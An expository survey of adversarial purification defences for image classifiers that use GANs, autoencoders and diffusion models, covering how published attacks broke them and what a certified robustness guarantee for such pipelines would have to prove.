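# Provable robustness for adversarial defences that use generative models

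## Classifiers defended by a generative model

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The change is often too small for a person to see. One family of defences leaves the classifier as it is and first passes every input through a generative model (a neural network that produces realistic images), in the hope of removing the attacker's changes. This approach is usually called adversarial purification, and the learned map that cleans the input is called a purifier.

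A purifier can learn from ordinary images, without examples of attacks, and engineers can add it to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier. But the evidence for these defences comes mostly from tests against known attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them, so a guarantee of robustness would require a proof.

### What the attacker may do

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of 32-by-32-pixel images with ten labels, is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Given a clean image $x$, the attacker may submit any image $x'$ in the perturbation ball around it:

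$$\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The radius $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, and the norm $p$ determines how it is measured. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to eight steps at once. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, so within a given radius the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

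On CIFAR-10, a guarantee for the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 does not carry over to the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5, or vice versa, because each contains images that the other excludes. The corners of the $\ell_\infty$ ball lie at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74 from the clean image, far outside the $\ell_2$ ball. The $\ell_2$ ball contains images with one drastically altered pixel, which lie outside the $\ell_\infty$ ball.

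Work on guarantees assumes that the attacker knows as much as possible about the defence. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes a "white-box" attacker who has the network's architecture and all its parameters. For a purification defence, white-box access has to include the purifier, because a guarantee that depended on keeping the purifier secret would fail if its weights leaked.

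A purifier $P$ and a classifier $f$ form a pipeline, $f(P(x))$. An attacker who knows both can attack the pipeline as a single classifier. Meng and Chen (2017) tried this on their own purifier in *MagNet*, using a strong existing attack, and all the resulting adversarial examples got past the defence.

### Three kinds of generative model

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a short list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and $G$ improves until the discriminator does badly. A defence keeps only the generator. The set of all images that $G$ can produce is called its range, which is a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images because the code is much shorter than the image. An ordinary GAN has no component that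 maps an image back to its code, so a defence that needs the code has to search for it or train another network to predict it.

A variational autoencoder has a built-in encoder, which maps an image to a small region of latent codes, and a decoder, which maps a code back to an image. Training pushes the pair to reproduce the input while keeping the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution. A defender purifies an input by encoding it and decoding the result, hoping that compressing the image into a code removes the attacker's changes. This takes one pass through each network and no search.

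In a diffusion model, a fixed forward process gradually adds Gaussian noise to an image until only noise remains. A learned reverse process starts from noise and removes it in small steps. Each step requires the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images at that noise level. The score gives the direction in which the current image would most quickly become more probable. The true score cannot be computed for natural photographs, so a neural network learns to approximate it. A defence can start the reverse process partway through, from an image that already contains some noise.

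### One photograph, two defences

Suppose a classifier predicts whether the person in a photograph is wearing glasses. An attacker takes a picture of a woman in glasses and alters it, within the perturbation ball, to produce a picture $x'$ that the classifier labels "no glasses".

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, never hand $x'$ to the classifier at all. Their defence draws $R$ latent codes at random. From each one it takes $L$ steps of gradient descent, nudging the code so that the generated image moves towards the input, which means reducing

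$$\|G(z)-x'\|_2^2$$

The purifier keeps the best code it has found, $z^*$, and the classifier labels $G(z^*)$, a synthetic face that resembles the photograph. If the generator cannot produce the attacker's speckle, the synthetic face does not contain it. A purifier that replaces the input with the closest image it can find in the range of a generator is called a projection defence.

The search can get stuck in many places, so its result depends on how many starting codes it tries. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with $L=100$ and no attack, one classifier behind the defence was 70% accurate when the search started from a single code and 98% accurate when it started from ten. With $L=200$ and $R=10$, the defence looked excellent against the fast gradient sign method, a simple one-step attack. The attack cut another digit classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%, but with Defense-GAN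 in front, the same classifier was 98.8% accurate under attack.

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, does something quite different with the photograph. It first adds noise up to a chosen time $t^*$:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. The picture is now grainy, and the random changes are much larger than the attacker's pattern, but the coarse content, including the glasses, is still visible. DiffPure then runs the reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0, using the learned score, and passes the resulting face to the classifier. Because both stages draw random numbers, two runs on the same photograph give different faces.

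Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.64% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. They measured accuracy under attack on 512 test images because attacking a diffusion model takes a lot of computation. Later evaluations found lower accuracy under attack.

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) purifies images using a model that gives each pixel value a probability based on the pixels before it. It goes through the pixels in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a small distance of the original. This greedy pass approximates a search for the most probable image in the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball around the input, which is intractable. With an attack radius of 8/255, PixelDefend raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 0% to 46% against the strongest attack in the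 test. MagNet purifies images with a plain autoencoder, an encoder and decoder that learn to copy clean images, and adds detectors that reject inputs too far from normal ones.

In all these designs, changing the input more removes more of the attack but may also change the label. In Defense-GAN, the number of search steps, $L$, controls this trade-off. As $L$ rose from 400 to 1,600, accuracy on clean digits kept improving, but accuracy under attack fell from 93.3% to 90.8% because the longer search began to reproduce the adversarial noise. The corresponding setting is $t^*$ in DiffPure and the distance each pixel may move in PixelDefend.

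Nie and colleagues also compared several purifiers on the glasses task, using photographs of celebrities. With a variational autoencoder, accuracy was 99.43% on clean photographs and 0.00% under attack. With DiffPure at one noise setting, it was 93.87% and 89.47%. The autoencoder probably failed because it copied its input too closely, including the adversarial perturbation.

### Why purification should work

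The argument for all of these defences starts with the rarity of natural images. Almost any random list of 3,072 numbers looks like static. Meng and Chen describe normal images as lying on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and adversarial examples as lying off it with high probability. Because the classifier trained only on images from the manifold, its training did not shape its behaviour a short distance away, where the attacker finds errors. Moving the input back to the manifold makes it resemble the images the classifier was trained on. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) adds that a diffusion model trained on clean images tends to move noisy ones towards the clean domain.

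Song and colleagues tested the first half of this. They trained their pixel model on clean CIFAR-10 images and measured the probability it assigned to attacked ones. For every attack they tried, this probability was typically several orders of magnitude lower than for clean images.

This is real evidence, but it has limits. Random noise of the same size also made images improbable, yet it barely hurt the classifier, so being off the manifold does not by itself explain the errors. More seriously, the attacks in this measurement were designed only to fool the classifier, not to keep the image probable. An attacker who knows the generative model can search for perturbations that do both, and Song and colleagues note that their model detects changes that lower the probability much more easily than changes that raise it.

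The second half of the argument, that moving back undoes the attack, is even weaker. The nearest natural-looking face to $x'$ might be a face without glasses. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that, under ideal training, the average distance from a clean image to the generator's range shrinks to zero. This explains why purification should do little harm to clean images, but an average over clean data gives no guarantee for the particular image an attacker picks. They themselves call the claim that the projection removes adversarial noise a hypothesis.

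Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, checked whether purification with diffusion models brings attacked images closer to the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, purification with the standard noisy sampler increased the $\ell_2$ distance to the originals from 1.077 to 3.641. The distance also increased with other samplers, attacks and distance measures, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A score for perceived similarity got worse too.

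A looser version of the argument is partly right, because purified images as a group resembled clean images more closely than the attacked images did. But across purifiers and noise settings, closer resemblance did not reliably go with greater robustness. Diffusion purification therefore does not help a classifier by recovering the original picture, and a proof that assumed it did would start from a false premise.

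### Measured and certified robustness

Every accuracy under attack reported so far was measured by running particular attacks and counting the images that still got the right label. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a failed attack shows only that this attack found no adversarial example. A better search might find one. In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) likewise describe DiffPure's results as significant but empirical, with no provable guarantee.

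A certificate is a proof that the predicted label cannot change for any input in a stated set, usually a perturbation ball. The proof does not depend on the attack method, so it also covers attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system both labels correctly and certifies at that radius. The label must be correct as well as certified, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

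Suppose a system labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. The best available attack breaks 20 of those, so the measured robust accuracy is 70%. If a verification method certifies 40, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 70%. Nobody knows which of the remaining 30 images are safe, because the method can fail to certify a safe image when its bounds are too loose.

Gaps of that size are normal. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the best certified accuracy that Li and colleagues list in a ranking up to August 2022 is 40.06%, for a specially built network with no generative model in front. DiffPure's measured accuracy under attack at the same radius was 70.64%. These figures don't show which system is more robust, because the certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the measured accuracy is an upper bound.

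Certificates can also be either deterministic or probabilistic. If the ball contains an adversarial example, a deterministic method never issues a certificate, while a probabilistic method refuses to issue one with at least some high probability, such as 99.9%. The randomness comes from the method's own sampling, and the bound holds for any input the attacker chooses, so the attacker cannot raise the chance of a wrong certificate above the limit, which is 0.1% in this example.

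Cohen and colleagues issue probabilistic certificates using randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input. They used 100,000 copies per image and accepted at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. On ImageNet, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, compared with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 3.0, with a noise level better suited to large radii, certified accuracy was 12%.

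## How these defences fared under attack

An attacker who has a network's parameters usually follows its gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel affects the classifier's error. A purifier can make this gradient harder to use without making the pipeline more robust. PixelDefend's pixel-by-pixel replacement offers no useful gradient. A diffusion purifier draws new random numbers on every run, and it uses its network so many times that computing an exact gradient can exhaust a graphics card's memory. An attack may then fail even though many adversarial examples exist.

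Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine uncertified defences from a single machine-learning conference obscured the gradients that attacks rely on. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. Against a purifier with no usable gradient, they ran the real purifier forwards but computed the gradient as if it had returned its input unchanged. This shortcut, which they named BPDA, works when a purifier's output resembles its input. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over several random draws.

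Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the whole pipeline as impractical. Using BPDA, Athalye and colleagues cut this to 9% on the full test set, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of about 8/255. They also found that PixelDefend added no robustness when placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier, one trained on attacked images.

### Adversarial examples inside the generator's range

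Athalye and colleagues showed on MNIST that Defense-GAN's generator could reproduce an attacker's changes, contrary to the argument for the defence. They found images $G(z)$ close to clean digits that the classifier labelled differently from the originals. Because these images already lie in the generator's range, a perfect projection would return them unchanged and the classifier would get them wrong. They put the accuracy of Defense-GAN with perfect projection at 0%.

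The real Defense-GAN did better because its search does not reliably find the closest generated image. It returned an image slightly different from $G(z)$, which often spoiled the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, leaving accuracy at 55%.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) described a more effective attack in *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They also searched for adversarial images within the generator's range, but favoured those that were still misclassified after small random changes, presumably because the defence's imprecise search introduces similar changes. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3% with the settings Athalye and colleagues had used, and to 5% with the settings its designers recommended. The accuracy of a plain projection defence that also rejected inputs too far from the range fell to 0%.

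Jalal and colleagues allowed the attacker a large change, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.0051 per pixel, or about 4.0 over a whole digit by their formula. Elsewhere in the same work, they measured the robustness of MNIST classifiers at 1.5. Defense-GAN may therefore hold up better against smaller changes, but nobody can infer that from its design. A guarantee would have to rule out mislabelled images inside the generator's range and cover the search the defence actually runs, since the ideal projection and the real one behaved so differently.

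### DiffPure with better gradients

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure with one classifier and 71.29% with a larger one. They computed gradients by the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation numerically instead of storing every step of the purifier. The accuracy of these gradients depends on the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked DiffPure using a copy with fewer denoising steps, which was small enough to calculate gradients directly. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images, five runs and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. With the smaller classifier and the same attack, robust accuracy was 74.38% using adjoint gradients and 46.84% using direct gradients. With the larger classifier, robust accuracy was 51.13% using direct gradients.

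The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack, which Nie and colleagues had used, left the smaller classifier with 63.60% accuracy even with the better gradients. Projected gradient descent left it with 46.84%. This simple method takes repeated small steps along the gradient while staying inside the perturbation ball, and here each gradient was averaged over 20 random draws.

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) then computed gradients through the full purifier, recomputing intermediate results to save memory. On 512 images, over three runs, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 45.83%. Doubling the number of attack steps or random draws changed this by less than the variation between runs, but the figure is still only an upper bound on DiffPure's robustness. In the same comparison, DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA was 81.40%, probably because a diffusion purifier's output does not stay close to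 its input, as Liu and Wei's distance measurements showed.

Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, the purifier from *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, which pulls each denoising step towards the input to preserve the image's content. Its accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under the direct attack. Under the same direct attack, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance and 6.88% with guidance based on structural similarity, although the structural similarity version had the best accuracy on clean images, 93.75%. Guidance that kept more of the input evidently also kept more of the adversarial perturbation.

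Diffusion purification did not help a classifier that was already robust. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, its accuracy under attack fell from 69.03% to 58.24%. Doubling the number of noising steps lowered it further, to 52.97%.

### One purification or many

DiffPure can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how many runs the evaluator counts. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of purifications of some attacked image lead to the wrong label. One random purification gives the right label with probability $1-q$. The chance that $N$ purifications all give the right label is

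$$(1-q)^N$$

For $q=0.2$, the image survives a single run 80% of the time but ten runs only 11% of the time. Scoring one run therefore gives a fair, if noisy, estimate of robustness against an attacker who has one try, but overstates it against a spammer who can send the same image repeatedly. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *DiffHammer*. They also argued that averaging gradients over all random runs weakens an attack, and they concentrated theirs on the purifications that were easiest to break.

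In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) fixed errors in how earlier attack code calculated gradients. One was a rounding mismatch in the time steps that, at DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting, made the error in the gradient as large as the gradient itself. With the repaired gradients, they ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. After each step they purified the image ten times and counted the attack as a success if any purified copy was misclassified. DiffPure's accuracy was 17.19% under AutoAttack and 10.16% under DiffHammer's attack with the repaired gradients.

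This worst-of-ten rule is harsh because it gives the attacker up to a thousand chances per image, and some of the successes may be due more to luck than to a good perturbation. Kassis and colleagues computed the clean accuracy, 89.06%, from a single purification. Clean accuracy would be lower under the same rule, so the gap between 89.06% and 17.19% exaggerates the attack's effect.

A defender can respond by purifying each input many times and taking the most common label. If each purified copy has a chance $q=0.2$ of being misclassified, the chance that more than half of ten copies are wrong is about 0.6%. But voting does not help when most purifications of an image fail. If $q=0.6$, a vote over many copies is almost certain to be wrong. The table gives the robust accuracies that Kassis and colleagues measured under both rules.

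| Purifications per check | DiffPure, no copy wrong | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, no copy wrong | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

Voting over 128 copies thus recovered about 13 points for DiffPure and 24 for GDMP. Lee and Kim had found that voting improved accuracy on clean images, by 8.17 points in one setting with 40 runs, but left robust accuracy about the same. The results may differ because the single-copy figures in the table come from a test that let the attacker stop at the defence's first failure, even if it was due to chance, and voting removes much of this randomness. Some of the recovery probably comes from that, rather than from extra robustness to the perturbation itself.

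Techniques designed for attacking diffusion models added little once the gradients were correct. *DiffAttack* (2023) had attributed the failure of older attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, and its method added objectives at intermediate denoising steps. When Kassis and colleagues ran this method with their corrected gradients, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy was 39.45%, the same as under the standard attack.

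Kassis and colleagues also attacked MimicDiffusion, a later purifier that builds its output from pure noise, guided by the input. The MimicDiffusion paper had reported 92.67% robust accuracy with one CIFAR-10 classifier. The input could affect the output only through the guidance, which the original gradient calculation had left out. When Kassis and colleagues included it, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 copies, and to 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure.

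### An attack outside the norm ball

The second attack by Kassis and colleagues spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's random noise masks less easily than sharp changes to single pixels. The changes are limited to a score of at most 0.05 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, rather than by an $\ell_\infty$ bound. This attack reduced DiffPure to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even when DiffPure used majority voting.

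These numbers can't be compared directly with the others, because an image that passes the LPIPS test may lie well outside the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255. The attack therefore doesn't show that DiffPure's robustness inside that ball is 3%, and a certificate for the ball would not protect against the attack. The LPIPS threshold came from earlier work on which changes people notice. Whether it is the right threshold depends on human vision, so it can't be established by a proof about the network.

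### What happens to the perturbation

It is hard to explain why better gradients weaken purifiers so much if purifiers remove adversarial changes. Liu and Wei separated the effect of the input from the effect of the purifier's randomness. When they purified one image repeatedly with different random draws, the directions in which it moved had an average correlation of 0.22. When they fixed the random draws and varied the input within a small neighbourhood, the correlation was 0.93. By their measure, the purifier's randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as the variation in the input.

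A diffusion purifier mostly moves an image in a random direction. An attacker who doesn't know the random draw follows a poor gradient, and Liu and Wei found that averaging over draws does not fully fix the problem. They cite another group's test that controlled for the randomness, in which DiffPure's accuracy was 16.8%.

Some of the robustness is real, however. With the random draws fixed, purification shrank the neighbourhood of an image from an $\ell_2$ radius of about 1.00 to 0.24, and models that compressed more gained more robustness. The compression mainly reduces changes that lead away from natural-looking images. Changes along the manifold of natural images largely remain, much as adversarial digits exist inside Defense-GAN's range.

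Purifiers also share weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, made adversarial images against one diffusion purifier and passed them, unchanged, to eight other defences, including simple filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion purifiers. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 radius, the images fooled the other pipelines 80.4% of the time on average. All the pipelines used the same classifier, which makes the attacker's task easier but does not explain the whole result, since images made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion ones.

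### Tests of newer purifiers

For the purifier ADBM, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones, and tested it with the same strong attack they had used on DiffPure. With a fast five-step sampler, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, against 42.2% for DiffPure. The best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison kept 70.72%, but it had trained on this kind of attack. Under an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 1, that classifier fell to 28.98%, while ADBM kept 63.3%. This is a strong argument for purification when a defender cannot predict the kind of attack.

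More recent work has not settled on a common test. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses AutoAttack with full gradients so that its results can be compared with those of adversarial training, but it cites evidence that projected gradient descent averaged over random draws is the stronger test for diffusion purifiers. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) supplies exact gradients for purifiers that are both iterative and random, and describes these purifiers as particularly susceptible to attacks with accurate gradients.

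*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA because full gradients take too much computation, and leaves one rival purifier out of the adaptive test because each evaluation takes three diffusion passes. DiffPure scored 81.40% under BPDA but only 45.83% under a better attack, so a good score under BPDA is weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust.

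### The attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that few real attackers have the purifier's parameters, a large graphics card and enough time, and DiffPure has held up well against attacks that need less access. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that used only the pipeline's outputs. These cut an undefended classifier's accuracy to between 9% and 17%, but accuracy with DiffPure stayed above 92%, close to the 93.93% it reached on clean images. Images made against the undefended classifier lowered accuracy with DiffPure only slightly more, to 91.49%.

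But defences can do worse against an attacker who knows something about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. JPEG compression, a much simpler defence than a generative model, kept 40.0% accuracy on 60 pages against an attacker unaware of it, and 8.3% against one who had adapted to it. To make their transferred images, Wang and colleagues needed only a different purifier to practise on, with no access to the target purifier or even its outputs.

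The attacks also take less computing time than one might expect. Kassis and colleagues report that one gradient averaged over ten purifications takes about 17 seconds on a single A100, a data-centre graphics card. A hundred steps would take less than half an hour per CIFAR-10 image, or about an hour and a half with 128 purifications per gradient, and an attacker can do this work in advance. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not increase robustness.

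That is too strict for a mass-market spam filter, where half an hour per image could well deter a spammer who needs thousands of different ones, but it is right for a target on which an attacker would spend half an hour. The defender spends time on every input, including the harmless ones. In the same tests, DiffPure took 5.29 seconds to purify one small image once, and 26.53 seconds to produce the 128 copies for a majority vote.

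## What a certificate would have to say

A defender who wants a guarantee must first choose which statement to prove, and some plausible statements give much less protection than they seem to.

Take a purifier that always returns the same output for the same input. Write $B_\epsilon(x)$ for the perturbation ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a clean image $x$, and $y$ for the correct label of $x$. The pipeline keeps the correct label over the whole ball if

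$$f(P(x'))=y\quad\text{for every }x'\in B_\epsilon(x)$$

This is the label guarantee, and it is what a user wants. Xiao and colleagues use nearly the same definition. Their robust radius is the size of the largest ball around a clean image in which every input gets, after purification, the label that the classifier gives the clean image. The label guarantee also requires that label to be correct.

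The label guarantee doesn't restrict what the purified image looks like. If the purifier turns one woman in glasses into a different woman in glasses, the glasses classifier still gives the right answer. The guarantee also covers every image in the ball, even when the radius is large enough that a person would label some of them differently. For those images, it would require a wrong answer.

### Splitting the proof between purifier and classifier

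Proving the label guarantee in one go means analysing two networks at once. A defender can instead choose an intermediate set $S$ of images and prove one statement about each network:

$$P(x')\in S\ \text{ for every }x'\in B_\epsilon(x),\qquad f(s)=y\ \text{ for every }s\in S$$

Together these imply the label guarantee. Purification maps any $x'$ in the ball to an image in $S$, and the classifier gives every image in $S$ the label $y$, so $f(P(x'))=y$.

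The converse also holds. If the label guarantee is true, $S$ can be the exact set of purified images, so splitting the proof loses nothing in principle. In practice, the exact set of a deep network's outputs usually has a very complicated shape, so a verifier replaces it with something larger and simpler, such as a box. The proof can then fail even though the guarantee is true, because the box may contain images that the classifier gets wrong but that no input in the ball leads to.

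Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applies it to a car that must stop at red lights. One proof covers the braking system and assumes that the camera network reports a red light correctly. Another proof shows for which inputs the network does so.

Duong, Shriver and colleagues use the same rule inside a single network in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. In their worked example, two numbers pass from the first half of a small network to the second. A quick calculation places them within ±5 and ±10, which is too loose for the second half of the proof. Random samples stay within ±2 and ±4, but untested inputs could exceed those bounds. The method guesses ±3 and ±5, fails to prove those bounds, and uses the results of the failed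 attempt to get ±4 and ±7, which it can prove for the first half and which are tight enough for the second. On 140 properties of seven networks, the method proved nearly seven times as many as existing verifiers, largely because verifying each part takes less memory than verifying the whole network.

Duong and colleagues prefer to cut a network where few numbers pass from one part to the next. In a CIFAR-10 pipeline, the purifier passes 3,072 numbers to the classifier, but an autoencoder's latent code is much shorter. It may therefore be better to cut inside the purifier, at the latent code, so that $S$ is a set of codes and the decoder is treated as part of the classifier.

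Diffusion purifiers often move an image further from the original, so a small ball around the clean image is a poor choice for $S$, even though the classifier may already have a certificate for one. Wang and colleagues transferred attacks between purifiers and found that purification weakens or redirects a perturbation more often than it reverses it. A realistic $S$ would have to include images well away from the original whose correct label is still the same, and nobody has a simple formula for those.

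Păsăreanu and colleagues call finding suitable assumptions the main challenge of the approach. They grouped known inputs into clusters and tried to prove that a network gives the same label throughout each cluster. For a drone collision-avoidance system, which has five inputs compared with the thousands in an image, they proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong labels.

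The purifier's guarantee must also be compatible with the classifier's, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) assigns this check to system-level reasoning. A proof that purified images stay within an $\ell_2$ distance of 4 from the original is no use if the classifier is certified only to 0.5.

### Staying inside the generator's range

Projection defences come with a property that sounds like a guarantee. Whatever the attacker submits, the purified image is one that the generator can produce:

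$$P(x')\in\{G(z): z\text{ is a latent code}\}\quad\text{for every }x'\in B_\epsilon(x)$$

This range guarantee implies nothing about labels. A purifier that replaced every input with the same generated picture of a 3 would satisfy it. The range can't serve as the intermediate set either, because a digit generator produces all ten digits and no single label is correct for all of them. If the generator is invertible, with as many numbers in the code as in the image, its range may include every possible image, and then the guarantee wouldn't exclude any output.

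Classifiers also make mistakes on generated images. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, trained a separate generator for each digit, so that every generated image had an intended label. A medium-sized classifier correctly classified 99.76% of test images, 99.15% of images from ordinary generators and 93.16% of images from generators trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Some of these errors come from the generators. When five people looked at 100 generated digits, four were either rubbish or not identifiable as the intended digit. The range guarantee still holds for such an image, even though it may have no correct label.

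### Two lines in the plane

A small example shows how much damage a minor error in the range can do. Suppose an image is just two numbers, so it is a point in the plane. Class A lies on the horizontal line at height 0 and class B on the horizontal line at height 1. The generator has learned exactly these two lines. The purifier moves each input to the nearest point on them, and the classifier labels the lower line A and the upper line B. The attacker can move a point a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$.

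An attacker who moves a class A point by less than 0.5 leaves it closer to the lower line than to the upper one. The purifier moves it back onto the lower line, perhaps some distance from where it started, and the classifier labels it A. The label guarantee therefore holds for every perturbation below 0.5.

The certificate holds even though the projection jumps at height 0.5, because a ball of radius below 0.5 around a clean point never reaches the jump. Two inputs just above and just below that height end up a distance of 1 apart, however close together they were, so the projection has no finite Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs) over the whole plane.

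Now give the generator one small flaw. It can also produce a horizontal sliver, 0.02 wide, at height 0.2, and the classifier labels the sliver B. Take the class A point directly beneath its centre. If the attacker raises the point to height $h$, it is $h$ from the lower line and $0.2-h$ from the sliver. The purifier picks the sliver when

$$0.2-h<h,\quad\text{that is, when }h>0.1$$

The certified distance for that point falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

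The usual measure of a purifier's quality is reconstruction error, the average distance between a clean image and its purified version. Here the error is zero with or without the sliver, because every clean point still lies in the learned range and the purifier returns it unchanged. If the clean data were slightly noisy, the sliver would lower the error by a minute amount, because adding points to a range can only bring the nearest one closer. For exact projection, a low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence against spurious branches.

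Other averages miss the sliver too. If each line is 100 units long and the generator spreads its samples evenly, about one sample in 10,000 lands on the sliver. The average certified distance barely moves, because class A points more than 0.7 to either side of the sliver's centre keep their full 0.5. An average over clean data weights each place by how often clean images occur there. An attacker can aim for a place where they never occur, so a certificate needs a bound on the worst case over the ball:

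$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,\|P(x)-x\|_2}_{\text{average error on clean images}}\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\underbrace{\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\|P(x')-x\|_2}_{\text{worst error in one ball}}$$

Even the worst-case error is only a means to an end, since a large error along the correct line would do no harm.

Relabelling the sliver as A would restore the distance of 0.5 for class A. But a class B point directly above the sliver would be safe only up to 0.4, because below height 0.6 the sliver is closer than the upper line. That is much better than 0.1, but removing the sliver from the range would be even better.

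The flaw is plausible because a continuous generator whose codes come from one unbroken region cannot produce both lines and nothing else. As the code moves gradually from one that gives a point on the lower line to one that gives a point on the upper line, the height of the output must pass through every value in between. The generator's range therefore contains a bridge between the lines, and the classifier's label changes somewhere on it.

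*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) proves a version of this for probabilities. The codes are drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, and the data fall into separate pieces, with one or more for each class. If there are fewer Gaussians than pieces, and the classes are far enough apart, then at some point the generator's density is above a threshold and the real data's density is below it.

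They also tested the effect on three sets of curves in the plane. They pushed points 0.2 away from their curve and had a projection defence bring them back. On two interlocking half-circles, the purified points were on average 0.647 from their original positions when the generator had too few bumps, and 0.148 when it had one bump per class. On three spirals, the average distances were 1.523 and 0.443. Part of the error came from searches that began on the wrong curve, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the bridges. Using one bump per class also does not remove a bridge from the generator's range. Gaussian bumps give every code some probability, so the bridge becomes rare, but a purifier can still land on it unless the defender also restricts the codes it may use.

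### Two roles for a generative model

"Correct under learned transformations" can describe two quite different results. It can mean that the pipeline gives the right label after the purifier has applied its own learned map to any input in a pixel ball, which is the label guarantee. It can also mean that a classifier is right on inputs that a generative model describes:

$$f(G(z))=y\quad\text{for every }z\in Z$$

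Here $Z$ is a region of latent codes, and no purifier is required. Guarantees for learned perturbation sets have this form, because each set contains the variants of an input described by a region of latent codes.

If the generative model is the purifier, its errors are part of the system being verified, so no sound proof can succeed where they lead to a wrong label. If the model instead defines the inputs, its errors change what the proof covers. For example, if a face generator cannot produce thin-framed glasses, a proof over its outputs leaves out everyone who wears them, and nothing in the proof shows the omission.

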